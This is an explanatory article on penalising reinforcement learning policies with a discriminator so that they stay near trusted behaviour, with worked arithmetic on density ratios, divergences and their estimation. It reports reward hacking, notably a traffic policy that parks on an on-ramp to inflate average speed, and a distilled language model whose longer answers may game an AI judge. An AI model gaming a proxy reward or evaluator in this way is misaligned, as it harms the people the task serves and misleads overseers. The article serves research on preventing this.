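# Discriminators as policy regularisers in reinforcement learning

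## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a computer program through trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers often base the reward on a stand-in for what they want, because what they want is hard to measure. A discriminator used as a policy regulariser is meant to limit the damage when the stand-in fails to match their goal. It is a classifier that learns to tell the program's behaviour apart from behaviour people already trust, and training subtracts a function of its output from the reward.

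A traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows the kind of damage at issue. A neural network drove some of the cars on an on-ramp that merges into a highway. The other cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which they travel as fast as they can and brake when they come too close to the car ahead. The network received the positions and velocities of its own cars and of their immediate neighbours, and it output an acceleration. The aim was short commutes, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars, which seems close to that aim.

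Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. As an invented example, suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it parks and never reaches its destination, the other nine drive at 30 and the average over all ten is 27. Parking therefore earns more reward when the reward is average speed.

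The remedy relies on the fact that human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp. A classifier learns to tell records of what trusted drivers do from records of what the program under training does. Its raw output, the logit, is positive where a situation looks more like the program and negative where it looks more like the trusted drivers. Some function of the logit, multiplied by a weight λ (the penalty coefficient), is then subtracted from the reward, and training continues. The classifier can easily recognise a car parked on a ramp as untypical of the trusted drivers, so the program is penalised for parking there. Pan and colleagues had already suggested putting a detector of aberrant behaviour into the training objective, and they warned that the program would then be optimising against the detector. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure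 Regularization*, built a working version and tried it on the same traffic problem. Other discriminators learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and for those a positive logit means "more like the unsafe data".

### Policies, returns and rewards

At each time step the environment is in some state s (here, where the cars are and how fast they are going), and the program takes an action a (an acceleration). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The policy under training is the *learner*. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the return of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

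J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to one, so J is a weighted average of the per-step rewards, not a total.

The problem involves two reward functions. The *true reward* is what the designer wants but either cannot write down or cannot observe, such as short commutes for everybody. The *proxy reward* is what training optimises, such as average speed.

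A *safe policy* is one that performs reasonably, though possibly much worse than the best policy, and does not exploit the proxy. Some papers call it the base, reference or trusted policy. It can be a hand-written controller or an imitation of human behaviour. For the traffic problem, Laidlaw and colleagues generated driving records from the standard model of human driving and trained a network to copy them. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, one author classified policies as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by looking at their true reward, which a simulator can compute. Outside a simulator, the designer has to justify calling a policy safe on other grounds, such as its track record.

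*Reward hacking* is what happens when a learner optimises a plausible proxy and ends up below the safe policy on the true reward:

J(learner, true reward) < J(safe policy, true reward)

This definition compares the learner's true reward with that of the safe policy, which the designer already had. A learner that finishes with a mediocre true reward has not hacked the reward if it does at least as well as the safe policy. If it does worse, the designer would have been better off not training at all.

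"Plausible" needs a definition, because otherwise any absurd reward would qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the state-action pairs that the safe policy visits. They found that average speed meets this condition when the safe policy imitates human driving. Pan and colleagues had reported a negative correlation for essentially the same traffic problem, the only negative one among their environments. The two findings are probably compatible, because a correlation depends on which situations are sampled, and Pan and colleagues sampled runs of their own learners, once very early in training and once at the peak of proxy reward. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but this no longer holds once a policy has discovered the parked car.

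### The occupancy measure

To say how far a learner has departed from the safe policy, one needs a description of behaviour that covers where a policy ends up as well as what it chooses. The occupancy measure is such a description. For each state-action pair it gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

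The shares are never negative and add up to one, so μ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs.

In this example, a car is either moving or parked on the ramp, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The car starts out moving. At each step the learner stops it with probability 0.25 and otherwise keeps going, and a parked car stays parked. The car is therefore still moving after t steps with probability 0.75ᵗ. Since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the discounted share of time spent moving is 0.2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the parked state gets the other 0.5. Three quarters of the moving share goes to continuing and one quarter to stopping. The safe policy never stops. The true reward is 1 while the car moves and 0 while it is parked. The proxy reward is 0.7 while the car moves and 1 while it is parked, because parking frees the highway.

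| State and action | Learner's occupancy | Safe policy's occupancy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, keep going | 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Moving, stop | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Parked, wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each occupancy by the reward in its row and adding up gives the return. The learner gets 0.5 on the true reward and 0.85 on the proxy, and the safe policy gets 1 and 0.7. (The safe policy only ever meets one reward value here, so the correlation test for a plausible proxy is undefined. The example is good for the bookkeeping and no more.)

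That return equals the average reward under the occupancy measure is true in general:

J(π, R) = sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

The proof regroups the terms of the original definition, which adds up expected rewards step by step, so that they are summed by state-action pair instead. This form is useful because μ depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including the true one. This means a designer who cannot see the true reward can still compare occupancy measures. A discriminator makes the comparison practical by estimating the density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner produces a given pair than the safe policy does.

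### How a changed reward changes the policy

Both research groups trained their traffic policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO runs the current policy and logs every state, action and reward. For each logged action, it estimates whether the discounted rewards that followed were better or worse than a second network had predicted for that state. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much one round of updates can change the probabilities. PPO uses only the logged reward values, so it needs no formula for the reward, and the values can come from any source.

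Editing the logged rewards therefore steers the policy. In the two-state example, each parked step earns a reward of 1 and each moving step earns 0.7, so stopping turns out better than predicted and PPO makes it more frequent. Deducting 0.5 from every parked step lowers its reward to 0.5, and the same stop actions then turn out worse than predicted. The reward at the moment of stopping is unchanged, but the discounted sum used to judge the stop action includes the later deductions. In Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, the discriminator affects PPO only through this edit. The algorithm collects the log, trains the discriminator, rewrites the rewards using its output, and passes the log to PPO.

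### Penalty, constraint and filter

A discriminator penalty is a price on departure from trusted behaviour. The learner remains free to depart wherever the proxy reward pays for it. A constraint is a limit: maximise the proxy reward subject to a departure of at most some stated amount. The difference shows up in the two-state example. With a fixed deduction of less than 0.3 per parked step, the best policy parks at once, and with more than 0.3 it never parks. No fixed price singles out a policy that spends a tenth of its time parked. A constraint does so directly, and the learner meets it by stopping with a probability of about 3% per step. (A discriminator's deduction is not fixed. It grows as the learner visits a pair more often, which softens the jump.)

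Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning in general should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty's coefficient sets how much task performance is traded for the requirement, and only indirectly determines how far the requirement is met. Finding a coefficient that gives the right level takes trial and error. In one of their examples, the search took seven full training runs for a network that had to be 50% sparse. They also point out that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that raising a stated limit relaxes it. To illustrate an alternative, they keep the penalty but adjust its coefficient during training, raising it while the limit is violated and lowering it when the limit is met with room to spare.

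Laidlaw and colleagues treat a penalty and a constraint as equivalent, at least when introducing the idea. This is close to right for a search over all possible policies. The return is linear in the occupancy measure and the usual distances between occupancy measures are convex, so each limit on the distance has a matching penalty coefficient. But nobody knows that coefficient beforehand, and real training searches over network weights, where the problem is not convex. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept penalties for soft preferences. Whether staying near the safe policy is a preference or a requirement depends on what happens when the learner strays from it.

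A filter works on single actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by whether they replace an unsafe action with a safe one, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask it so that the learner can never pick it. All three need a check that computes every state the action could lead to and confirms that each is safe and leaves at least one safe way to continue. The check may reject safe actions, but it never passes an unsafe one, during or after training. A penalty gives no such guarantee, and it protects least early in training, before the learner has been penalised.

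A filter requires a specification of what counts as unsafe and a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety. Where no such model exists, the method does not apply. The specification can also leave out behaviour that should be prevented. A filter against collisions would allow a car to block the ramp, since a car standing still there need not hit anybody. Filters can be combined with penalties. Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when they also deducted reward each time the filter intervened.

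### What "safe" means here

In the phrase "safe policy", and in everything a discriminator measures, "safe" means "similar to data someone trusts", which doesn't prove that the policy avoids harm. The classifier is trained on state-action pairs, each labelled with the set it came from, and this data doesn't record whether an action hurt anyone. If the trusted drivers tailgate, a learner that tailgates to the same degree receives no penalty for it. The learner receives the same penalty for a merging manoeuvre better than any in the records as for an equally unfamiliar bad one.

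The reason to penalise unfamiliar behaviour anyway is that the designer has no evidence that the proxy is reliable there. A policy's support is the set of state-action pairs it ever visits, and the correlation between proxy and true reward describes only the safe policy's support. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) ask how bad the true reward could be while still fitting everything the designer knows. They find that it could be arbitrarily bad on pairs the safe policy never visits, because no condition constrains it there. Their guarantee, like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, therefore covers only learners that stay within the safe policy's support.

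## How a classifier measures the distance between two behaviours

In a realistic traffic simulator, the positions and speeds of the cars combine in too many ways for a designer to tabulate how often a policy reaches each state. But the designer does have two logs of state-action pairs, one from the learner and one from the safe policy. A classifier that learns to tell the logs apart provides the density ratio directly, without first estimating either occupancy measure.

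An invented example with three state-action pairs shows the arithmetic. The safe policy spends 70% of its discounted time cruising, 29% merging and 1% standing on the ramp, where the safe policy in the two-state example never stopped. The learner has begun to exploit the proxy and stands on the ramp 20% of the time. The last three columns are calculated from the first two, using natural logarithms.

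| State and action | Safe policy's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Density ratio | Best logit | Probability of "learner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.34 | 0.42 |
| Merging | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Standing on the ramp | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

### The best logit is the log of the density ratio

For each pair the classifier outputs a logit d, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that the pair came from the learner. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. That comes to log(1 + e^(−d)) for a pair from the learner's log and log(1 + e^d) for a pair from the safe policy's log. Let p be the learner's occupancy of some pair and q the safe policy's. If the loss is averaged over each log and the two averages are added, this pair contributes

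loss(d) = p · log(1 + e^(−d)) + q · log(1 + e^d)

The slope of this function is (q·e^d − p)/(1 + e^d). It is negative as long as e^d is smaller than p/q and positive afterwards, so the loss has a single minimum, at

d = log(p/q)

For standing on the ramp, the contribution to the classifier's loss is 0.146 at a logit of 0, falls to 0.040 at 3.00, and rises again to 0.051 at 5. It rises because the safe policy also stops there on rare occasions, and at a logit of 5 the classifier assigns such a high probability to "learner" that each of these stops adds a large loss.

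Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) gave essentially this proof in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, for a discriminator that separates real images from generated ones. They worked with probabilities, and found that the best probability for a class is its density divided by the sum of the two densities. Other losses have their minimum at the same value, including the Brier score, which squares the error in the probability. A loss that only counted mistakes would not work, because any positive logit on the ramp pair would be as good as 3.00.

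The proof assumes that the logit at each pair can be set independently. A neural network can't quite do that, because its weights affect many pairs at once, so in practice its logit is a smoothed version of the log ratio. Smoothing also helps, because almost no state in a continuous simulator occurs twice.

### Unequal logs and swapped labels

Bayes' rule gives the same result by counting. If a pool contains 1,000 pairs from each policy, about 200 of the learner's pairs and 10 of the safe policy's show standing on the ramp. The odds that such a pair came from the learner are therefore 20 to 1, which is the density ratio. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) uses this identity to estimate density ratios with ordinary classification software.

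Now put in 4,000 pairs from the safe policy and keep the learner's 1,000. The ramp pair appears 200 times and 40 times, the odds drop to 5 to 1, and the best logit is 1.61. In general

d = log(p/q) + log(number of learner samples / number of safe samples)

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, correct for unequal sample sizes by multiplying the odds by the inverse ratio of the sizes. Without this correction, every logit in the example is too low by 1.39. If a penalty subtracts the logit itself, the error adds the same bonus to every step. The bonus is harmless when all episodes have equal length, but it can change behaviour when the learner can end an episode early. Averaging the loss over each log separately, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, removes the offset.

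The samples must also match the quantity one wants to measure. The occupancy measure discounts later steps, whereas all steps in a raw log have equal weight. A classifier trained on raw logs therefore estimates a ratio of undiscounted visit frequencies, unless the designer weights or samples the steps to match the discount.

Papers disagree about which class gets the label 1. Goodfellow and colleagues give it to the real data, which here corresponds to the safe policy, and Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan follow them. Laidlaw and colleagues give it to the learner. Under Goodfellow's convention, the ramp pair has a logit of −3.00 and a probability of 0.05. Anyone who combines a discriminator from one paper with a penalty formula from another should check that both use the same labels, because subtracting a logit with the wrong sign rewards the learner for leaving the safe policy.

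### From logits to divergences

A logit describes one pair. A divergence sums up the difference between two whole distributions in a single number, which is zero when they are identical. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the learner's average log ratio:

KL = sum of p · log(p/q)

In the example this is 0.50 × (−0.34) + 0.30 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.44. The χ² divergence squares the differences and divides them by the safe policy's occupancy:

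χ² = sum of (p − q)²/q = sum of p · (p/q − 1)

This gives 3.67. Standing on the ramp dominates both sums, but χ² gives it far more weight, since the pair enters as 19 where KL has 3.00. (This weighting is one reason for preferring χ² as a penalty.)

Estimating either divergence takes only the learner's log and the logits:

- KL is approximately the average of d over the learner's samples.
- χ² is approximately the average of e^d − 1 over the same samples.

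The order of the two policies matters. KL drops to 0.20 and χ² to 0.26 when the safe policy comes first, because the average is then over a policy that is rarely on the ramp. The order is easy to get wrong. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) gives a formula for χ² that divides by the first distribution, but the function listed beside it leads to division by the second.

With KL, a single sample can contribute a negative value, although the divergence itself is never negative. Each cruising sample, for example, contributes −0.34. When Laidlaw and colleagues train language models, where they can compute the ratio exactly, they add e^(−d) − 1 to each logit d. This term averages to zero over the learner's samples as long as the learner visits every pair that the safe policy visits. The three values become 0.06, 0.001 and 2.05. Their average is still 0.44, but the estimate varies less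 from one sample to the next.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both policies with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ · KL(learner, m) + ½ · KL(safe policy, m)

Since m is positive wherever either policy goes, no ratio in this formula can exceed 2, and JS never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Here it is only 0.061. It is symmetric, and its square root is a distance in the mathematical sense, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes. JS is also half the difference between the total loss from always answering 50% and the total loss of the best possible classifier. In the example, these losses are 2·log 2 = 1.386 and 1.264, and half the difference is 0.061. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this identity for their generator.

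All these divergences depend on what the classifier receives as input. Changing the units does not affect them, because any reversible re-encoding leaves the ratio unchanged (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, 2023). Leaving out information, however, can shrink them. If the inputs did not distinguish merging from standing on the ramp, the two pairs would become one, with occupancies of 0.30 and 0.50. KL would fall from 0.44 to 0.09 and χ² from 3.67 to 0.19, even though the learner would block the ramp just as often.

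### What an imperfect classifier still guarantees

A trained classifier never quite reaches the lowest possible loss. For JS, a higher loss gives a lower estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true divergence. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008) developed a more general version of this idea before adversarial networks existed. They estimated divergences and likelihood ratios by solving a convex optimisation problem, and analysed how fast the estimates converge, in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*. Nowozin and colleagues later used this more general version to train image generators.

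The idea covers every divergence of the form

D = sum of q · f(p/q)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL has f(u) = u·log u, and χ² has f(u) = (u − 1)². A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. So if r is the classifier's guess at the ratio, one can replace f(p/q) by the tangent to f at r, and the sum can only get smaller. The unknown ratio p/q then drops out, and averages over the two logs are all that remains. For KL the result is

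KL ≥ 1 + (average of d over learner samples) − (average of e^d over safe samples)

The two sides are equal when every logit is right. This bound is a different quantity from the plain average of logits given earlier, as the next table shows. In the table, the logits for cruising and merging are always exact, while the logit for standing on the ramp is in turn too low, exact and too high.

| Logit for standing on the ramp | 2 | 3.00 (exact) | 4 |
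|---|---|---|---|
| KL, average of logits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| KL, lower bound | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| χ², average of e^d − 1 | 1.15 | 3.67 | 10.59 |
| χ², lower bound | 2.08 | 3.67 | −8.30 |

The bounds never exceed the true values, but they can be uninformative, as with the bound of −8.30 on a quantity that cannot be negative. The plain averages can be too high or too low. Laidlaw and colleagues use the plain average to estimate χ² in their algorithm, so they may overestimate it. Because χ² uses e^d, a logit that is too high by 1 nearly triples the estimate. The bounds are also guaranteed only for averages over the full distributions. If a classifier has memorised its training samples, the bound computed on those samples can exceed the true value, so a careful check requires fresh samples.

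Nowozin and colleagues tested the bound on a problem small enough to solve by numerical integration. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, training the curve and a small network together. For KL, the bound was 0.280, while the true divergence of the best possible fit was 0.283. For χ², the corresponding values were 0.638 and 0.646. The gap was wider for a divergence that adds KL in both directions, at 0.515 against 0.571. These results are encouraging, but the problem had only one dimension and its two distributions overlapped heavily.

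### Where the estimate breaks down

If the safe policy never stands on the ramp, then q = 0, the second term of the loss vanishes, and the loss keeps falling as the logit rises. No finite logit minimises the loss, and both KL and χ² are infinite. In practice, the logit depends on how long the classifier is trained and how smooth the network is. It is still positive, so the learner is still penalised, but the size of the penalty no longer measures how far apart the two policies are.

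When the two policies share no pairs, the best discriminator outputs exactly 1 on one side and 0 on the other, as *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) proves. An image generator may then stop improving, because it learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, and a constant output has zero slope. PPO doesn't use that slope, but a policy trained with it can have a similar problem. If every pair within the learner's reach carries the same penalty, no action brings it closer to the safe policy than any other. Using the exact divergences doesn't help, because they don't depend on how near two states are. For example, the ratio is infinite both for braking slightly harder than any trusted driver ever has and for parking permanently.

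Finite logs can also make the ratio appear infinite when the true ratio is moderate. In 100 samples from the safe policy, standing on the ramp has a 37% chance of never appearing, which makes the apparent ratio infinite. It has a 37% chance of appearing once, which gives the correct ratio of about 20, and an 18% chance of appearing twice, which gives about 10. A designer who finds no ramp stops in the log cannot tell whether trusted drivers never stop there or rarely do. Ho and Ermon (2016) describe this problem in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where they train policies to copy an expert. In a large environment, most of the expert's recorded occupancy values are exactly zero because data is limited, and matching them exactly would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs. They therefore looked for measures that penalise differences smoothly.

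More data helps little when the two distributions are far apart. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) trained a classifier to separate samples from two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the classifier's estimate of the density ratio was still far off. Neither the model nor the optimiser could explain the error, because the classifier could represent the correct ratio and the researchers used a grid search to find the best value of its single parameter.

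A rough calculation explains why. The chance that even one of the 10,000 broad samples lands within three standard deviations of the narrow peak is about 1 in 40. Usually there is an empty gap around the peak, and a classifier can draw its boundary almost anywhere in that gap and get nearly every sample right. These boundaries imply very different ratios, and the loss barely distinguishes between them. (The ramp pair shows a mild version of this. Its loss is 0.047 at a logit of 2 and 0.040 at 3.00, though the first implies a ratio of 7 and the second a ratio of 20.)

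Rhodes and colleagues call this the density chasm. They generally saw it when KL exceeded about 20, but a lower KL is not necessarily safe. In their experiment with two bell curves, KL was only about 13, yet the error shrank only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets by gradually blending samples from one distribution into samples from the other. A separate classifier output compares each dataset with the next. Neighbouring datasets are harder to tell apart than the original two, which makes each estimated ratio more accurate. Multiplying the ratios amounts to adding their logits, so four steps with a logit of 3 each give a total of 12. In a test on bell curves, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On a problem with 320 dimensions, it remained accurate up to a divergence of about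 80, whereas the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* proposes another remedy, a classifier with more than two classes.

It is less clear how well the chain would work for policies. Rhodes and colleagues tested it on bell curves and on images of characters and digits. Blending a cruising car with a parked one may give a situation that no policy could produce, and in their digit experiment the quality of the result depended on the blending method. The chain also needs the second distribution to be positive wherever the first is, so it can't repair missing support. Laidlaw and colleagues use a single classifier. In their traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators, the learner starts as a copy of the safe policy, so the two distributions are close at first, and a penalty that works should keep them close.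 The estimate is least reliable when the learner has drifted far from the safe policy, which gives the learner errors to exploit.

### A check against exact values

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their discriminator against exact values in one environment, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes in which the policy administers insulin. They computed the exact log ratio of the state occupancy measures for the safe policy and a policy trained with their penalty, then plotted the discriminator's output against it. They judged the output a good approximation but gave no figure for the error.

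The check shows that the theory can hold for a real neural network and finite logs. However, it covers only states, and the main method also needs the ratio for state-action pairs. It also tests only one learner, which was penalised for drifting during training. In the same simulator, a learner trained without any penalty drove its patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Plotting the discriminator's output for a learner like that would be a harder and more useful test, because the penalty has to prevent such behaviour.

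## Where the method comes from: adversarial networks and imitation learning

A classifier that measures the distance between two distributions can also provide a training signal for reducing it. Researchers first used classifiers this way to generate images, then to imitate experts, and later to provide an extra term alongside a task reward. The formulas changed little, although some are poorly suited to this last use.

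### Two networks in a game

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image x and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both on a single number, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

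V is the discriminator's classification loss with the sign reversed, so a generator that lowers V against the best possible discriminator reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of generated and real images. At equilibrium, the two distributions are identical, the discriminator outputs one half for every image, and neither network can do better by changing alone. V is then −log 4, or about −1.39, the value *Game of GANs* (2021) gives.

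The convergence proof assumes that each network's output can change freely at every point, as Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains. In practice, training changes the networks' weights instead. V is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical convergence conditions then fail. Practitioners alternate gradient steps on the two networks without a guarantee that training will converge.

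They also usually train the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) reports that this works better early in training, when the images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. The reason is that the original objective, log(1 − D), is almost flat when the generator is at its worst. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the logit has size 0.01, compared with 0.99 for log D. The same flatness occurs when a policy replaces the generator.

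### The generator becomes a policy

Ho and Ermon replaced the generator with a policy and the images with state-action pairs, and named the result generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They wanted to copy an expert from recorded behaviour alone, with no reward and no chance to ask the expert for more data. Behavioural cloning, the simplest existing approach, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, but small errors can accumulate and lead the policy into states that the records don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this problem better. It looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, and then trains a policy on that cost. However, many versions have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost.

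Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages of inverse reinforcement learning together amount to matching occupancy measures. The restrictions on the cost function determine which distance between occupancy measures the policy minimises. With no restrictions, the match is exact. Earlier methods allowed only weighted sums of hand-picked features, which scale to large problems but cannot reproduce an expert whose behaviour no such sum explains. Ho and Ermon chose a restriction that turns the search for a cost function into the training of a logistic classifier. The distance then becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

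minimise JS(learner, expert) − β · (randomness of the learner's actions)

(Their JS is twice the one defined earlier, and β is zero in all but one of their tasks.) The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and log its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, whose output D is now the probability that a pair came from the learner. The step pushes D up on the new log and down on the expert's records.
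3. Take a policy step with −log D as the reward for each pair. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy.

The environment supplies no reward. If the trusted drivers of the earlier three-pair example served as the expert, the learner would receive 0.88 for cruising, 0.68 for merging and 0.05 for standing on the ramp, so training would move it off the ramp. Once the two occupancy measures agree, D is one half everywhere and every pair earns the same reward, 0.69, so the learner has no incentive to change. Because the reward is always positive, longer episodes earn more, which can distort the imitation when an expert finishes its task early.

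Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost function and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on four of the tasks, with the least expert data they tried.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
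| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance on almost all the larger tasks and dataset sizes. Cloning caught up only partly with more data, scoring 5,661 on Humanoid with 240 trajectories. On Reacher, cloning did better than GAIL, which did worse than random actions when given four trajectories. Adding a small bonus for randomness raised that score to −32.4. For the larger tasks, each figure comes from 50 runs of one trained policy, so the results don't show how much GAIL's performance varies between training runs.

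GAIL reduces the need for expert data, but it still requires a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid it collected 75 million state-action pairs during training, and Ho and Ermon estimated that it needs about as much interaction as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function.

GAIL has a more basic limitation for a designer whose safe policy is mediocre. A learner that imitates that policy perfectly will be just as mediocre, because equal occupancy measures mean equal returns. The Humanoid score is above the expert's, but the difference is within the spread of the runs. Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RILe* that the discriminator also rewards the learner for reproducing flaws in the expert's data. They add a second learning agent, a teacher. The discriminator rewards the teacher, whose outputs become the learner's rewards. A more direct solution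 is to keep the discriminator and also give the learner a task reward.

### From the only reward to an added term

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) did this in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*. With D again the probability that a pair came from the learner, their reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · log D(s, a)

where r is the task reward. The learner now maximises its return minus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrations. That is occupancy regularisation in the form this method still has, and the learner can exceed the demonstrator wherever the task reward pays for it. Kang and colleagues wanted the demonstrations as a guide to exploration on tasks where reward is rare. On standard control benchmarks with such rewards, their method generally did better than GAIL and than training on the task reward alone, even with few and imperfect demonstrations.

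Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) had a different purpose in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors. They wanted animated characters to carry out tasks while moving like the people in a set of motion-capture clips. Their reward gives equal weight to the two aims:

r = 0.5 · (task reward) + 0.5 · (style reward)

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

Here D is a score, not a probability, and the discriminator learns by squared error to output 1 for movement from the clips and −1 for movement from the policy. It receives pairs of successive states, because motion capture records positions but not the actions that produced them. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to travel in a given direction at a given speed. A policy trained with varied locomotion clips followed a wide range of target speeds by changing its gait, although nobody had labelled the clips by gait or speed. Policies trained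 with a narrower set followed the targets less closely. The discriminator therefore combined well with a task reward, but the clips limited what the policy would do.

These formulas react differently to a learner that leaves the trusted data. The table applies each of them to the traffic example, assuming the best possible discriminator and ignoring weights. (For *AMP*, it treats each state-action pair as if it were a transition.)

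| Situation | Density ratio | Minus the logit | −log D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Merging | 1.03 | −0.03 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Standing on the ramp | 20 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Anything the safe policy never does | infinite | no lower limit | 0 | 0 |

Under −log D, standing on the ramp loses almost as much reward as the worst possible behaviour. A pair that both policies visit equally often receives 0.69, and a pair that only the learner visits receives 0, so leaving the trusted data entirely reduces the reward by at most 0.69λ per step. An exploit that adds more than that to the proxy reward still increases the total. Raising λ raises the maximum penalty but also strengthens the pull on ordinary driving. −log D has no upper limit, and it becomes very large on pairs that the demonstrator visits and the learner does not. This suits Kang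 and colleagues, who wanted to draw the learner towards demonstrated behaviour. To deter an exploit that adds a lot of proxy reward, a designer needs a penalty that keeps growing with the density ratio, as the logit does.

### Discriminators for language models

Language-model researchers also began with imitation. Companies often sell a model's answers but not the probabilities behind them, so a smaller student model cannot match those probabilities directly. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to score a teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), uses the discriminator's score as the student's only reward. It trains the student with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each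 prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The regulariser is a separate KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, that keeps the student's token probabilities near those of a frozen reference model.

On the main test, GPT-4o scored answers against reference answers it had written, with 50 meaning parity. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The teacher scored 51.7. But the student's answers also grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. A student that had matched the teacher's distribution would also have matched its length, and some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o scoring longer answers higher. Answers grew much longer when Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator before training the student, reaching as many as 1,300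 tokens after about 300 steps.

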